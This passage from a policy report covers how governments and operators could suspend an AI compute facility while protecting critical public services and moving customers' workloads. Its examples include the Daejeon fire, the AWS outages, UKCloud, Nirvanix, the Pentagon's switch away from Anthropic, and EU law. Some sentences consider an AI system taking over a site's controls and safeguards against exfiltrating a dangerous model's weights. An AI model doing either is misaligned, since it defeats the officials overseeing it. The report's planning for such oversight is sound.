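The operator then has to rank the services on the list. The most useful measure is the longest tolerable interruption, meaning the time a service can be completely unavailable before people come to serious harm. Four levels are probably enough:

- **Minutes:** dispatching ambulances. A caller with a heart attack can't wait for a restart.
- **A day:** hospital prescriptions. Staff can work from printed records for a shift or two, but errors and delays build up.
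- **A week:** benefit payments. Most people can manage a few days' delay, but some will soon be unable to buy food.
- **A month:** renewing business licenses. The government can extend the old ones.

The right level can depend on the date. A benefits system can be down for a week just after payday but not the night before it, and a tax system matters most in the week before the filing deadline. The Daejeon fire came just before Chuseok, one of South Korea's biggest holidays, when post offices are full of parcels. The customer should declare the worst time of year for an outage as well as how long an outage it can usually tolerate.

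Counting users is a poor substitute for this measure. Before the fire, South Korea graded systems partly by how many people used them. As a result, some systems with few users but a large effect on daily life had low grades, and engineers restored them late.

The Daejeon center also had no target times for restoring each grade. State auditors found that its staff began with the most damaged computer rooms instead of the systems that people needed most. Of 58 systems that should have had the highest priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four, according to Financial News' report on the audit, *BAI* (2026).

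Recovery was slow even though most systems had not burned. The fire directly damaged 96 of the 647 systems in the first count, and officials shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. It took three weeks to restore half of the 709 systems in a later count, and 95 days to restore them all. Smoke, dust and broken cooling equipment caused much of the delay, and an ordinary suspension would involve none of these. Even so, an official who shuts down a whole building as a precaution shouldn't assume its services will return the next day.

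The government now grades systems by how much harm an interruption would cause. Only 73 of the 15,033 systems (0.5%) are in the top grade, and another 157 are in the second. Under the committee's plan, engineers would restore top-grade systems within an hour, second-grade systems within 3 to 12 hours, and third-grade systems within one to five days. The other 94% would need only a backup copy stored elsewhere. In October 2026, the interior ministry repeated the one-hour aim for the most important systems (Choi, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*, 2026).

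These shares describe public systems in general, and a facility full of AI chips might host a different mix. But they suggest that only a small part of what public bodies run would need expensive protection. Grading the services still takes judgment. In February the committee used the national disease-control information system as an example of the second grade, but by August the government had put it in the first, according to Han's *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편* (2026).

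### Hidden dependencies

A service can stop while its own machines are still running if it relies on something else that has stopped. South Korea asks foreign visitors to give the address where they will stay on an electronic arrival card. After the fire, they could not enter one because the address data came from Daejeon. Immigration officers checked addresses at the counter and typed them in until the data came back on 29 September, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). A list of immigration systems would have revealed the problem only if it also showed where the addresses came from.

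A larger example began late on 19 October 2025 at the northern Virginia data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it started with a blank entry in the domain name system, the directory that programs use to look up each other's numerical addresses by name. The entry was for DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services use. Several copies of an automatic program kept the database's Virginia entry up to date. One copy, running unusually late, overwrote the current entry with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old entry as out of date, leaving it blank. Programs could no longer make new connections to the database, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

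The engineers restored the entry in less than three hours, but other AWS services had fallen behind or broken down by then, and the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The messaging service Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. An emergency team that had planned to coordinate through one of those services would have needed another way to communicate.

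For part of the night, some customers also could not log in to the AWS control panel for data centers in other regions, because their logins went through Virginia. Customers could not open technical support requests either. AWS had moved its support desk to another region, as planned, but a system that checked customers' accounts returned wrong results and locked out legitimate users. If an operator suspended a site that handled logins for its other sites, it could interrupt services that no order had mentioned.

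Machines already running in Virginia kept running, but for much of the outage AWS could not reliably start new ones. A service left on during a suspension should therefore have all the machines it needs, plus a few spares, running beforehand so that it does not depend on starting more.

An operator could find a critical service's dependencies by following an ordinary transaction and noting every outside system it uses. Logins, address lookups, encryption keys, software license checks and telephone lines are good places to start. The operator should then disconnect everything that isn't on the list and see whether the service still works. The operator would probably have to repeat this several times, since the first attempt will usually reveal a dependency that nobody wrote down.

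### A live duplicate at another site

The fastest protection is a second copy of the service that runs all the time at another site and can take over within seconds or minutes when the first one stops. This suits services such as ambulance dispatch. It is also the most expensive option, because the customer pays for two sets of machines.

In its plan for 2026, the Korean government budgeted 212 billion won for live duplicates of 13 systems, or about 16 billion won ($12 million) each. It budgeted 94 billion won to copy only the data of 121 systems to another site, or under 0.8 billion won ($600,000) each. The average budget for a live duplicate was therefore about 21 times as high, although those 13 systems were probably larger and more complex. For a service that uses AI chips, the second set of chips would probably be the main expense.

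A cheaper version keeps a smaller copy ready at the second site and enlarges it when needed. For services that can be down for 3 to 12 hours, the committee recommends keeping at least 20% of the system ready. South Korea's public health insurer told the committee that its standby systems take an average of an hour and a half to start.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, only 28 of the 647 systems at Daejeon had a standby server elsewhere, and none of the 96 that the fire destroyed did. In March 2024, at least one agency had requested a recovery system for its top-grade service, but the center replied that it would not build one until the government had settled its policy. Customers can't always buy protection that an operator doesn't want to provide, so a regulator may have to require operators to offer it.

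Even a service that can be offline for a month needs a copy of its data elsewhere. The fire destroyed G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working documents, and the 858 terabytes of files it held. About 125,000 people used it, and the center hadn't backed it up because it was large and slow, The Asia Business Daily reported in *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. The example facility's outgoing lines could send that much data to another site in about half an hour. A suspension wouldn't destroy files, but a customer with no copy elsewhere couldn't use them until the site reopened.

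The reason for a suspension can make a live duplicate useless. If an official bans a model because it is dangerous, the ban will presumably apply at every site, and a duplicate that uses the same model will have to stop too. If several governments suspend an operator's sites at the same time, a duplicate at another of those sites will also fail. The duplicate for a service that can't stop should therefore be hosted by a different operator and be able to run on a different model. The customer would have to test the second model in advance. A model that transcribes emergency calls slightly less accurately might be good enough, but not if it can't handle a regional accent.

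### Retained capacity

The operator could instead keep a small part of the suspended facility running for critical public services. The services would not have to move, so there would be no delay and nothing to copy. No known law provides for keeping part of a suspended data center running in this way.

How much capacity has to stay on during a suspension depends on how the operator has arranged the machines. If critical services are scattered among 100,000 chips, keeping them running means keeping on the power, cooling and network equipment for much of the site. To avoid this, the operator would need to move them beforehand into one hall, or part of a hall, with its own power supply, cooling and external network connection. This is much easier when building or refitting a site than during a crisis.

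Officials also need assurance that the retained hall is not being used to evade the order. They could have the network cables between the hall and the rest of the site unplugged, and read a power meter on the hall's own supply. If the order were meant to stop the training of very large models, these checks would provide much of that assurance, because a few thousand chips are too few to train such a model quickly. The checks would be less reassuring if the danger came from an already trained model, since a copy might run on a small number of chips.

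Retained capacity is therefore unsuitable for some emergencies, including any in which intruders or an AI system might have taken over the site's controls. It also doesn't work if a critical service runs on the model the government has banned. It is probably the best protection available when the problem is a missed security deadline or a flaw confined to the developer's machines.

Retained capacity saves the customer from paying for a second set of chips, but the operator has to keep staffing, guarding and powering a site that otherwise earns nothing. Retained capacity also gives the operator another argument against suspension.

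### A standby operator

Sometimes the problem is the company that runs the site. It might refuse to cooperate with the government, or a foreign court might forbid it to serve its customers. In either case, the machines could keep running if another company took over.

Microsoft has promised something like this in Europe. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said the company would appoint European partners to keep services going "in the unlikely event Microsoft were ever required by a court to suspend services", The Stack reported. Microsoft was already making such arrangements with Bleu in France and Delos in Germany. Bleu is a venture with the French companies Capgemini and Orange, and Delos belongs to the German software company SAP and works with Arvato Systems, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Microsoft also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland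 and give the partners the legal right to use it if they had to take over.

A year later the company had written its commitment into contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, according to Microsoft's *One year on* (2026). The contracts include a promise to contest in court "any order by any government" to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe. European customers mainly feared an order from Washington, but the promise as worded also covers orders from European governments. A minister who suspended a Microsoft site for safety reasons might therefore face a company with a contractual duty to contest the suspension in court.

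Nobody has had to use these arrangements in a court-ordered suspension. Besides the code, the partner would need working machines, passwords, encryption keys and people who had run the system before. For an AI service, it would also need the model weights, which a developer might be much less willing to leave with another company. A partner that already runs the site day to day could take over within hours, while one with only a contract and a copy of the code might need weeks.

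UKCloud's collapse is the closest real case of someone stepping in to run a cloud company for its public customers. The company had annual revenue of about £38 million, and its customers included the Ministry of Defence and the Met Office, the national weather service. It went into compulsory liquidation on 25 October 2022. The court put an official receiver in charge, with two special managers from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. In Hansard's *Written Statements* (2022), the minister responsible said that an ordinary liquidation would not have let the government protect public services in this way.

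The receiver kept the services running so customers could leave. The Cabinet Office, a central British government department, agreed to cover the receiver's costs and at first expected to pay for about six weeks. One software firm had already worked out it would need three months to move safely. By 22 February 2023, just under four months after the liquidation began, all the services had ended and the customers had moved to other suppliers, according to an official notice to creditors, *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*.

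Taxpayers and customers shared the cost of UKCloud's collapse. The Cabinet Office had estimated that it might spend up to £40 million. It provided £20 million and had recovered £2.5 million by April 2024, leaving a cost of £17.5 million, as PublicTechnology reported in *UKCloud collapse has cost Cabinet Office £17.5m so far* (2024). In November 2022 the liquidators raised customers' prices to about seven times the contracted rate, backdated to the first of the month, reportedly because the law did not allow them to trade at a loss. The software firm said the increase had created a "serious risk" that services would be interrupted.

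The minister, Jeremy Quin, reported in May 2023 that every UKCloud customer had moved "with no unexpected disruptions to public services", though his statement, *Contingent Liabilities* (2023), was the government's own assessment. The circumstances made this easier. The Cabinet Office said that most departments had left before the collapse, and Computer Weekly reported that the Cabinet Office had begun telling customers to move about three weeks earlier. UKCloud was also small, and its staff could lawfully keep its machines running.

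A standby operator for an AI facility would need a fee in normal times, regular practice on the site and an agreed price for running it during a suspension, so that customers didn't face a sevenfold price increase partway through. A standby operator wouldn't help if the danger came from the machines or the model, because a new company couldn't run them safely either.

### A manual fallback

Staff can also do the work without the suspended system, using telephones, paper or simpler software. A manual fallback works whatever the reason for the suspension, so every critical service should have one even if it has a live duplicate. Staff can switch to it within minutes if they have practiced. The costs are mostly training, printed forms and extra people on each shift.

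South Korea's disease control agency lost its reporting system in the fire for about a month. It had doctors and health officials report the most urgent diseases by telephone. Within a day, it had set up forms on a commercial online service that collected only essential details, for less urgent diseases that had too many cases to report by telephone. The agency later compared records for the main groups of diseases and found 3,913 cases in the temporary forms and 4,098 in the restored system. Later laboratory results probably explain part of the difference.

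Disease reports are short and fairly similar, which made them easy to collect by hand. A manual fallback will be weaker where the software handles a large volume of work or does something staff no longer know how to do. For example, doctors can read scans in the order they arrive, but urgent cases will wait longer, and a hospital that employs fewer doctors because of the software may not keep up for more than a day or two.

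Improvised substitutes can create new risks. When the Korean government's email system failed, civil servants turned to private messaging apps, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. If the government had approved an alternative beforehand, they could have kept working without sending official business through private accounts.

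### Five services at the example facility

Suppose that the public bodies at the example facility use their 10,000 chips for five services, all invented for this calculation.

| Service | Chips | Power (MW) | Longest tolerable interruption | What happens in a short-notice suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing and translating ambulance calls | 400 | 0.8 | 10 minutes | Stays on, with a live duplicate elsewhere |
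| Sorting hospital scans by urgency | 1,100 | 2.2 | 1 day | Stays on until it has moved |
| Checking and paying benefits | 500 | 1.0 | 1 week | Stays on until it has moved |
| Drafting replies to taxpayers' letters | 2,000 | 4.0 | 1 month | Stops; staff answer urgent letters |
| University climate research | 6,000 | 12.0 | 3 months | Stops; researchers save their work and wait |

The first three services stay on. They use 2,000 chips, a fifth of the public bodies' total, and draw 4 megawatts. The operator would also have to run shared storage, networks, login systems and cooling equipment that it can't turn down in proportion to the number of chips running. Allowing 2 megawatts for these brings the retained capacity to 6 megawatts, or 3% of the site's normal power. The two largest services stop because the choice depends on how soon people would miss a service, not on its size.

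The ambulance service stays on even though it has a duplicate, because the duplicate would otherwise have no backup. If officials were willing to leave only 3 megawatts running, the ambulance service would be the first to be switched off. Shared equipment would use 2 of those megawatts, leaving enough power for 500 chips. The operator could use them to sort scans from emergency departments only, and lend them to the benefits office the night before payday.

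This arrangement would suit a suspension over a security flaw in the developer's 60,000 chips, provided the operator could disconnect the retained hall from them. If the flaw were in the software that manages the whole site, officials might let the hall run only under close supervision while the scan and benefits services moved.

In an emergency, the operator might have to switch everything off. The ambulance service would switch to its duplicate system within its ten-minute limit, as long as the duplicate didn't rely on the site for logins or use the same dangerous model. Doctors would read scans in the order they arrived, with extra staff called in by the end of the day. The benefits office would have a week to act. It could ask the bank to repeat the previous month's payments and correct the errors later, but only if it had kept a copy of the payment file somewhere else.

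## Moving customers' workloads to other providers

The retained part of the example facility has room for only three public services. All other customers would have to wait for the site to reopen or move their workloads (the programs, data and settings they run) to another operator, called the receiving provider. No known law requires operators to prepare for such a move during a suspension. The steps below are a proposal based on how companies ordinarily change cloud providers.

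### A migration step by step

The service that sorts hospital scans by urgency uses 1,100 chips. If the facility were suspended at short notice, the service would keep running until it had moved to another provider, so it would move under better conditions than most customers' workloads.

The move starts with a notice from the operator. A useful notice gives the hour when each part of the site will stop, how long customers can still reach their data, which providers have agreed to take them, and whom to call. It must reach the people who run the software. If a hospital bought the service from a reseller, the reseller has to pass on the notice the same day.

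The customer then exports its data and settings. The data would include the scans and the trained model that sorts them. The settings, which are easier to forget, include the list of staff who can log in, the network rules that let each hospital connect, the encryption keys and the schedule of nightly jobs. An engineer can check a copy by computing a checksum (a short number derived from a file's contents) at both sites and comparing the two.

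Meanwhile, someone has to find 1,100 spare chips. Engineers could start work with a few dozen, but the service would need nearly all of them to handle a normal day's scans. Money and overtime can speed up most of the other steps, but they can't help if a provider has no spare chips. The operator should therefore reserve the chips as part of its plan, before any order to suspend.

Next, the customer rebuilds the service at the receiving provider. The customer's engineers install the programs, replace any parts that only the old provider offers, reconnect the hospitals, and test the service on scans that doctors have already read.

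If there is time, both copies then run on the same scans for a few days while staff look for differences. This needs two sets of chips and can happen only while the old site is still running. In an emergency, the customer would have to skip this step and find any errors while using the new copy.

At the cutover, the customer stops making changes at the old site, copies whatever has changed since the main export, and directs the hospitals to the new address. It should do this at a quiet hour and keep the old service ready for a few days in case the new one fails.

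Finally, the operator deletes the old copy and confirms the deletion in writing. In an ordinary move, this can happen about a month later. During a suspension, the customer may want to leave its data in place because it hopes to return, and investigators may want the machines left as they are. The operator also can't erase anything from a machine that is switched off. The deletion date should therefore depend on the customer's agreement and the regulator's permission.

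### What makes a workload hard to move

Customers often build on services that only one provider sells. Ramzanali (2025), who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, explains in *How to Regulate the Cloud* that many cloud products are similar across providers but differ in their programming languages, technical interfaces and tools. A program written for one company's database may need weeks of changes before it works with another's. Some customers avoid this by spreading their work over several clouds, but Ramzanali notes that such arrangements are far from comprehensive.

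AI chips are another obstacle. Software tuned for Nvidia's chips does not run unchanged on Google's or Amazon's own chips. Even with the right make of chip, a large model may need hundreds of them with fast connections between them and enough memory on each. A receiving provider with 1,100 free chips spread across eleven buildings could not run a job that needs them all together.

Software licenses can also stop a move. A license may cover only certain machines or a certain provider, or the program may not start until it has contacted a license server at the old site. The customer needs the supplier's written permission to run the software elsewhere, and should get it when signing the contract.

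Laws and contracts may also require some data, such as health records, to stay in a particular country. The customer then can't use spare chips abroad to process that data unless its regulator allows a temporary exception. A regulator could decide in advance which exceptions it would grant, so that a hospital wouldn't have to ask during a crisis.

A customer can make its workload more portable by using common software and packaging each program with everything it needs to run, but it then gives up some of the conveniences it pays a cloud provider for. A small firm whose service can be down for a month might reasonably decide that portability isn't worth the trouble. A customer that runs a critical public service should prepare to move and rehearse the move once a year.

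### Two weeks' notice at Nirvanix

Nirvanix, a San Diego company that stored data for other businesses, failed in 2013. It emailed its customers on 17 September and gave them two weeks to move their data, according to InfoQ's *Nirvanix shuts down* (2013). MacSurfer's *The Dark Side of the Cloud* quotes Steve Ampleford of Aorta Cloud, a reseller, as saying that some of the larger customers had 10 to 20 petabytes there.

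Many customers may not have known that the notice concerned them, because IBM had sold Nirvanix's storage under its own name (iTnews, *Enterprise cloud storage provider to shut down*). IBM offered to move those customers to its own storage services.

CoreSite, which owned data centers where Nirvanix rented space, also helped. Some of its buildings housed both Nirvanix and AWS, and it connected the two with a 10-gigabit-per-second link, according to InformationWeek's *Nirvanix Declares Bankruptcy; Customer Data Pours Out*. At full speed, one such link could carry about 1.5 petabytes in two weeks. A customer with 10 petabytes would have needed the whole link for 93 days.

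Nirvanix filed for bankruptcy protection on 1 October and extended the deadline to 15 October. Even with twice the time, a single link would have carried only about 3 petabytes.

Nirvanix's shutdown was in most ways an easy case. Its customers only had to move files, and Xconomy's *Nirvanix, San Diego Cloud Storage Services Provider, is Shutting Down* reported that the company's notice listed four large providers that offered similar storage. The machines also kept working. Customers of an AI facility given two weeks' notice would also have to find chips and rebuild their software. However, a well-funded suspended operator could keep its staff on to help for longer than Nirvanix could.

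### How long the copying would take

At the example facility's rate of 4 terabits (4 × 10¹² bits) per second, transferring its 400 petabytes (3.2 × 10¹⁸ bits) would take 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

That assumes the copying uses the lines' full capacity the whole time. In practice, the lines would also carry the site's ordinary traffic, some transfers would fail, and a receiving provider might store data more slowly than the lines could deliver it. At half speed, the copying would take 18.5 days.

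Customers who are still working change their data while the operator copies it. Suppose they change 1% of it, or 4 petabytes, each day. During a first copy at full speed, about 37 petabytes would change, and copying those would take another 21 hours. Another 3.4 petabytes would change in that time and take about two hours to copy. Each pass is shorter than the one before, and the total comes to about 10.2 days at full speed, or 22.7 days at half speed. Three weeks' notice would be enough at full speed but slightly too short at half speed, unless customers stopped making changes or left some old data behind.

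The order of the transfers matters too. A customer with 1 petabyte could leave in 33 minutes if it had the lines to itself, but might wait for days if the operator divided them equally among all customers. Critical public services should go first, and then it makes sense to move the customers with the least data. If half of the customers held only 20 petabytes between them, they could all finish in about 11 hours, which would delay the largest customers by less than half a day.

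The operator could move the data by truck if the lines are down. The data would fit on about 13,300 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Staff would have to copy the files onto fresh drives rather than remove the existing ones, because cloud storage systems usually split each customer's files into pieces and scatter them over many drives. The storage system would have to stay on during the copying.

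### Copies made beforehand

Iranian drones struck several AWS data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in early March 2026, and customers had to move with no notice. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight fires did further damage. AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", which are groups of data centers kept apart so that a single accident won't stop them all. Many customers therefore keep copies in two zones of the same region, but the strikes in Bahrain damaged more than one zone.

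Six months later, AWS said it could not restore resources and data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for reopening.

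The phrase "most customers" comes from AWS, which did not publish a number. The case is still good evidence that a copy in a different region is worth having.

These customers could also stay with AWS and keep using the same databases, logins and tools. An order to suspend one building would leave that option open, but an order covering all of an operator's sites would force customers to adapt their software to another company's systems. A customer whose records had to remain in Bahrain would have had no other AWS region there to move to.

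### Whether the customers would fit elsewhere

The example facility's commercial and public customers could find another 40,000 chips only if other providers have that many suitable chips idle. Suitable chips are of the right type, in large enough groups, and in a country where the customers' data may go. The share of suitable chips that must be idle is 40,000 divided by the total number of suitable chips those providers have.

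| Suitable chips at other providers | Spare share needed for scans and benefits (1,600 chips) | Spare share needed for all commercial and public customers (40,000) | Spare share needed if the frontier developer moves too (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.32% | 8% | 20% |
| 1 million | 0.16% | 4% | 10% |
| 2 million | 0.08% | 2% | 5% |

The first of these columns leaves out the ambulance service because it already has a live duplicate. The last column assumes that the order covers the site but not the developer's work. The developer would then be looking for 60,000 chips at the same time as everyone else, and could probably outbid a hospital for them.

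Providers do not generally publish how many of their AI chips are idle, so outsiders can't tell which row and column apply. The available evidence suggests spare capacity is scarce. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas in September 2026 that people don't realize how scarce capacity is, including capacity for inference (running trained models to answer requests). Copie has a commercial interest in AWS building more. But Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, which it would have less reason to do if many of its chips were idle.

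Ramzanali found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market and operate roughly six in ten of the world's AI data centers. If one of them had to suspend several sites at once, most of the replacement capacity would have to come from the other two.

The reason for the suspension also affects the supply of replacement chips. If a security flaw closed five sites like the example facility, their commercial and public customers would need 200,000 chips, a fifth of a fleet of one million. An international pause in training larger models would instead increase supply by freeing chips that developers had been using for training. A government planning such a pause could ask developers to offer those chips to displaced customers.

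Some customers don't need to move immediately, or at all. The climate researchers and the tax office, with 8,000 chips between them, can wait at least a month. If two-thirds of the commercial customers could also wait a month, the first wave would need 11,600 chips, about 1.2% of a fleet of a million. That might be feasible even though rehousing all 40,000 was not.

### Holding room for displaced customers

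Operators could prepare for a suspension by signing mutual-aid contracts, in which they agree to take some of each other's customers if one of them has to stop. Electric utilities already lend each other repair crews after storms. Such a contract costs little in normal times and gives engineers a reason to work out the technical details in advance. But utilities can spare crews when the weather in their own area is good, whereas a provider whose chips are all rented out would have to cut off its own customers to help. A promise to make "reasonable efforts" would probably produce nothing in a shortage, so the contract would have to specify how many chips would be available, of what type and how quickly. Operators might also need clearance from competition authorities, since they would be telling rivals how much spare capacity they had.

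Reserved capacity is more reliable. The customer or the operator pays a receiving provider to keep particular chips available. If an idle chip costs as much as a busy one, reserving replacements for all 40,000 chips would double the customers' chip bill, which few would accept. Reserving replacements for only the 1,600 used for scans and benefits would add 4%. The receiving provider could charge less if it rented the reserved chips at a discount to customers who agreed to leave at an hour's notice. Cloud companies already sell such interruptible capacity. The arrangement needs testing to confirm that the provider can clear the chips and that the critical service can start on them.

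The third option is a priority rule, under which a government would tell providers whom to serve first when capacity ran short. It could require them to offer their next free chips to critical public services, or to move less urgent work aside. The rule would cost almost nothing until it was used, and it could stop a rich developer from taking all the spare chips. But it would shift the harm to other customers, who may have done nothing to cause the problem and would want compensation. It would also need legislation, and it wouldn't make a hospital's software compatible with another provider's machines.

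A sensible plan would use reserved capacity for the few services that can't wait, and mutual-aid contracts with stated amounts of capacity for as many of the others as possible. Priority rules would be the fallback for suspensions that affected several sites. No known agreement or law provides for any of these measures for AI compute facilities.

### Customers who only call a model

Many organizations, like the clinic with the dictation software, only send requests to an AI developer's model and don't rent chips themselves. At the example facility, the model would run on some of the developer's 60,000 chips, so the 40,000-chip calculation does not include these customers, though there could be thousands of them.

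If another site has a copy of the model weights and enough chips to handle the extra requests, the developer can redirect requests there, and customers may notice only slower answers. Customers who keep little data with the developer have almost nothing to export.

The move is much harder if no other site can run the model, or if the order forbids the model itself, because the customer must then switch to a different one. Redirecting a program's requests may take minutes, but the new model will interpret the same instructions differently, format its answers differently and make different mistakes. Any special training the customer has paid for stays with the old model. The customer therefore has to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests, and for a medical or military system the tests may take much longer than the programming.

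The US government's phase-out of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 is the best-documented case of customers having to move to other providers. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology within six months, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk" the same day.

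Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the military's classified networks, as Scientific American reported. Putting the models to use took much longer. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the department would need more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

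The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that a memo of 6 March from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, allowed 180 days, or until 2 September, and that a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. Each level of the military then wrote its own instructions. The Air Force issued its order seven weeks after the April memo. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, more than halfway through the 180 days, although some had heard earlier. The laboratory wanted contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August. That was difficult because software companies build on one another's products, and a buyer may not know which model a product uses.

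The March memo allowed exemptions beyond the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The work had to be critical to a mission and directly support national security operations, with no workable alternative. The unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Only Davies could approve an exemption, CBS News reported. A suspension order for a compute facility could copy the first two conditions, but if hundreds of customers applied in the same week, requiring one official to approve every exemption would cause delays.

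Accounts differ on when the phase-out ended. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said everything on Maven, a data analysis system run by the contractor Palantir, had moved "months ago". In early October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But BBC sources said the military was still actively using Claude to analyze data the week before, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the BBC's report. By either account, the change took about seven months.

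Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026). But Palantir had done part of the work itself, and neither it nor the Pentagon has published test results. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

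The Pentagon had advantages that customers of a suspended facility would lack. The old model kept running during the switch, so staff could compare it with its replacements, and several developers wanted the contract. If a customer that large needed seven months to switch, a suspension with three weeks' notice would leave many model users with a poorly tested substitute or none at all.

The courts have not settled whether the government was entitled to blacklist Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California found the company's designation as a supply chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), but the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in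 a separate case about a different law (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. In a legal analysis from late November, Samuel Morse expected the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

If an operator challenged a suspension in court, its customers would not know until the ruling whether the suspension would stand. A hospital could not wait that long to move its workloads, but an ordinary business might export its data, reserve a few chips with another provider and delay the switch.

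### Switching rights in European law

The European Union's Data Act gives customers a right to change cloud providers. It has applied since 12 September 2025, according to *From hitch to switch*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys. As originally enacted, it requires every cloud contract to let the customer start switching at any time, with no more than two months' notice.

A transition period of up to 30 days follows. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud switching under the EU Data Act*, the old provider must keep the service running and secure during this period, and can extend it to a maximum of seven months if the move is technically complex. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, under the contract terms that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. The whole process could therefore take about four months, or ten with the longest transition.

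The provider must then erase the customer's data completely. Garrigues, another law firm, points out that for high-risk AI systems this duty has to fit with the record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act. Before agreeing to deletion, a customer should therefore export any records it must keep.

Kennedys explains that from 12 January 2027, providers generally can't charge customers for switching or taking their data out, although some exceptions based on costs remain. Providers may still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed contract early, according to Deloitte Legal's *Cloud switching EU Data Act*. In its wind-down plan, a provider should promise not to charge that penalty to customers who leave because of a suspension.

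The Act covers rented computers and ordinary online software, but Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025) describes it as unclear whether "AI as a Service" counts. Customers who rent chips can therefore be more confident that the Act covers them than those who only send requests to a model. Some of the rules don't apply to services largely custom-built for one customer. Providers may withhold data about the internal workings of their own service to protect trade secrets, as long as this doesn't obstruct the switch.

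Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Under Article 28, a firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations when it relies on an outside technology supplier. For services that support critical or important functions, it must also have an exit strategy, identify alternatives and plan the transition. A bank that uses the example facility should therefore already have much of what a customer would need under a wind-down plan.

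DORA also contains a power that resembles suspension. European authorities oversee technology suppliers they have designated as critical to the financial sector, and can recommend that a supplier fix a risk. If the risk remains, Article 42 allows a financial firm's supervisor, as a last resort, to make the firm temporarily stop using all or part of the service. The stop lasts until the supplier has dealt with the risk, and the supervisor can also require the firm to end its contract (DLA Piper, 2025). Supervisors must consider whether the stop would endanger the firm's operations, and must give the firm the time it needs to carry out its exit strategy.

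That last requirement would be worth copying in any law on suspending compute facilities. It currently protects only financial firms, and only from their own supervisors. If a minister used a different law to suspend a whole site, Article 42 would not require the minister to give a bank there any time. The supplier's machines also keep running under a DORA order, so a firm that has stopped using them can still fetch its data.

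### Rights against a provider that has to stop

A customer's right to switch providers is of little use when the old provider isn't allowed to run its machines. The Data Act requires the provider to maintain the service during the transition, but a suspension order could forbid that. A court would probably give the order priority, especially in an emergency. The customer might later win compensation, but that would be too late for a benefits office that needed its payment file that week.

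A customer's contract may also be with a cloud provider that doesn't run the facility. The Data Act gives the customer rights against that provider, but the provider can't export anything if the facility's operator has cut the power or the network lines.

Switching rights also suit customers who leave one at a time. When all customers leave at once, they compete for the same network lines, engineers and spare chips elsewhere. Although the Data Act requires the old provider to let them leave, it does not require any other provider to accept them.

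A suspension law could fix part of this by providing for an export period. The operator would switch off the AI chips on the agreed date but keep the storage system and network lines on, under supervision, until customers had collected their data. Storage needs far less power than the chips. For the example facility, a 30-day export period would cover the 18.5 days of copying at half speed and leave some time to fix mistakes. Customers would no longer be changing their data once the chips were off, so the extra passes would be unnecessary.

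Officials would have to prevent anyone from using the open lines to send out a dangerous model or stolen weights. They could limit each transfer to a provider the customer had named in advance, and compare the amount of data leaving with the amount the customer was known to store. If intruders had taken over the storage system or the network, officials would probably have to cut the lines anyway, and customers would have only the copies they had already made elsewhere.

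## Preserving model weights and customer data securely

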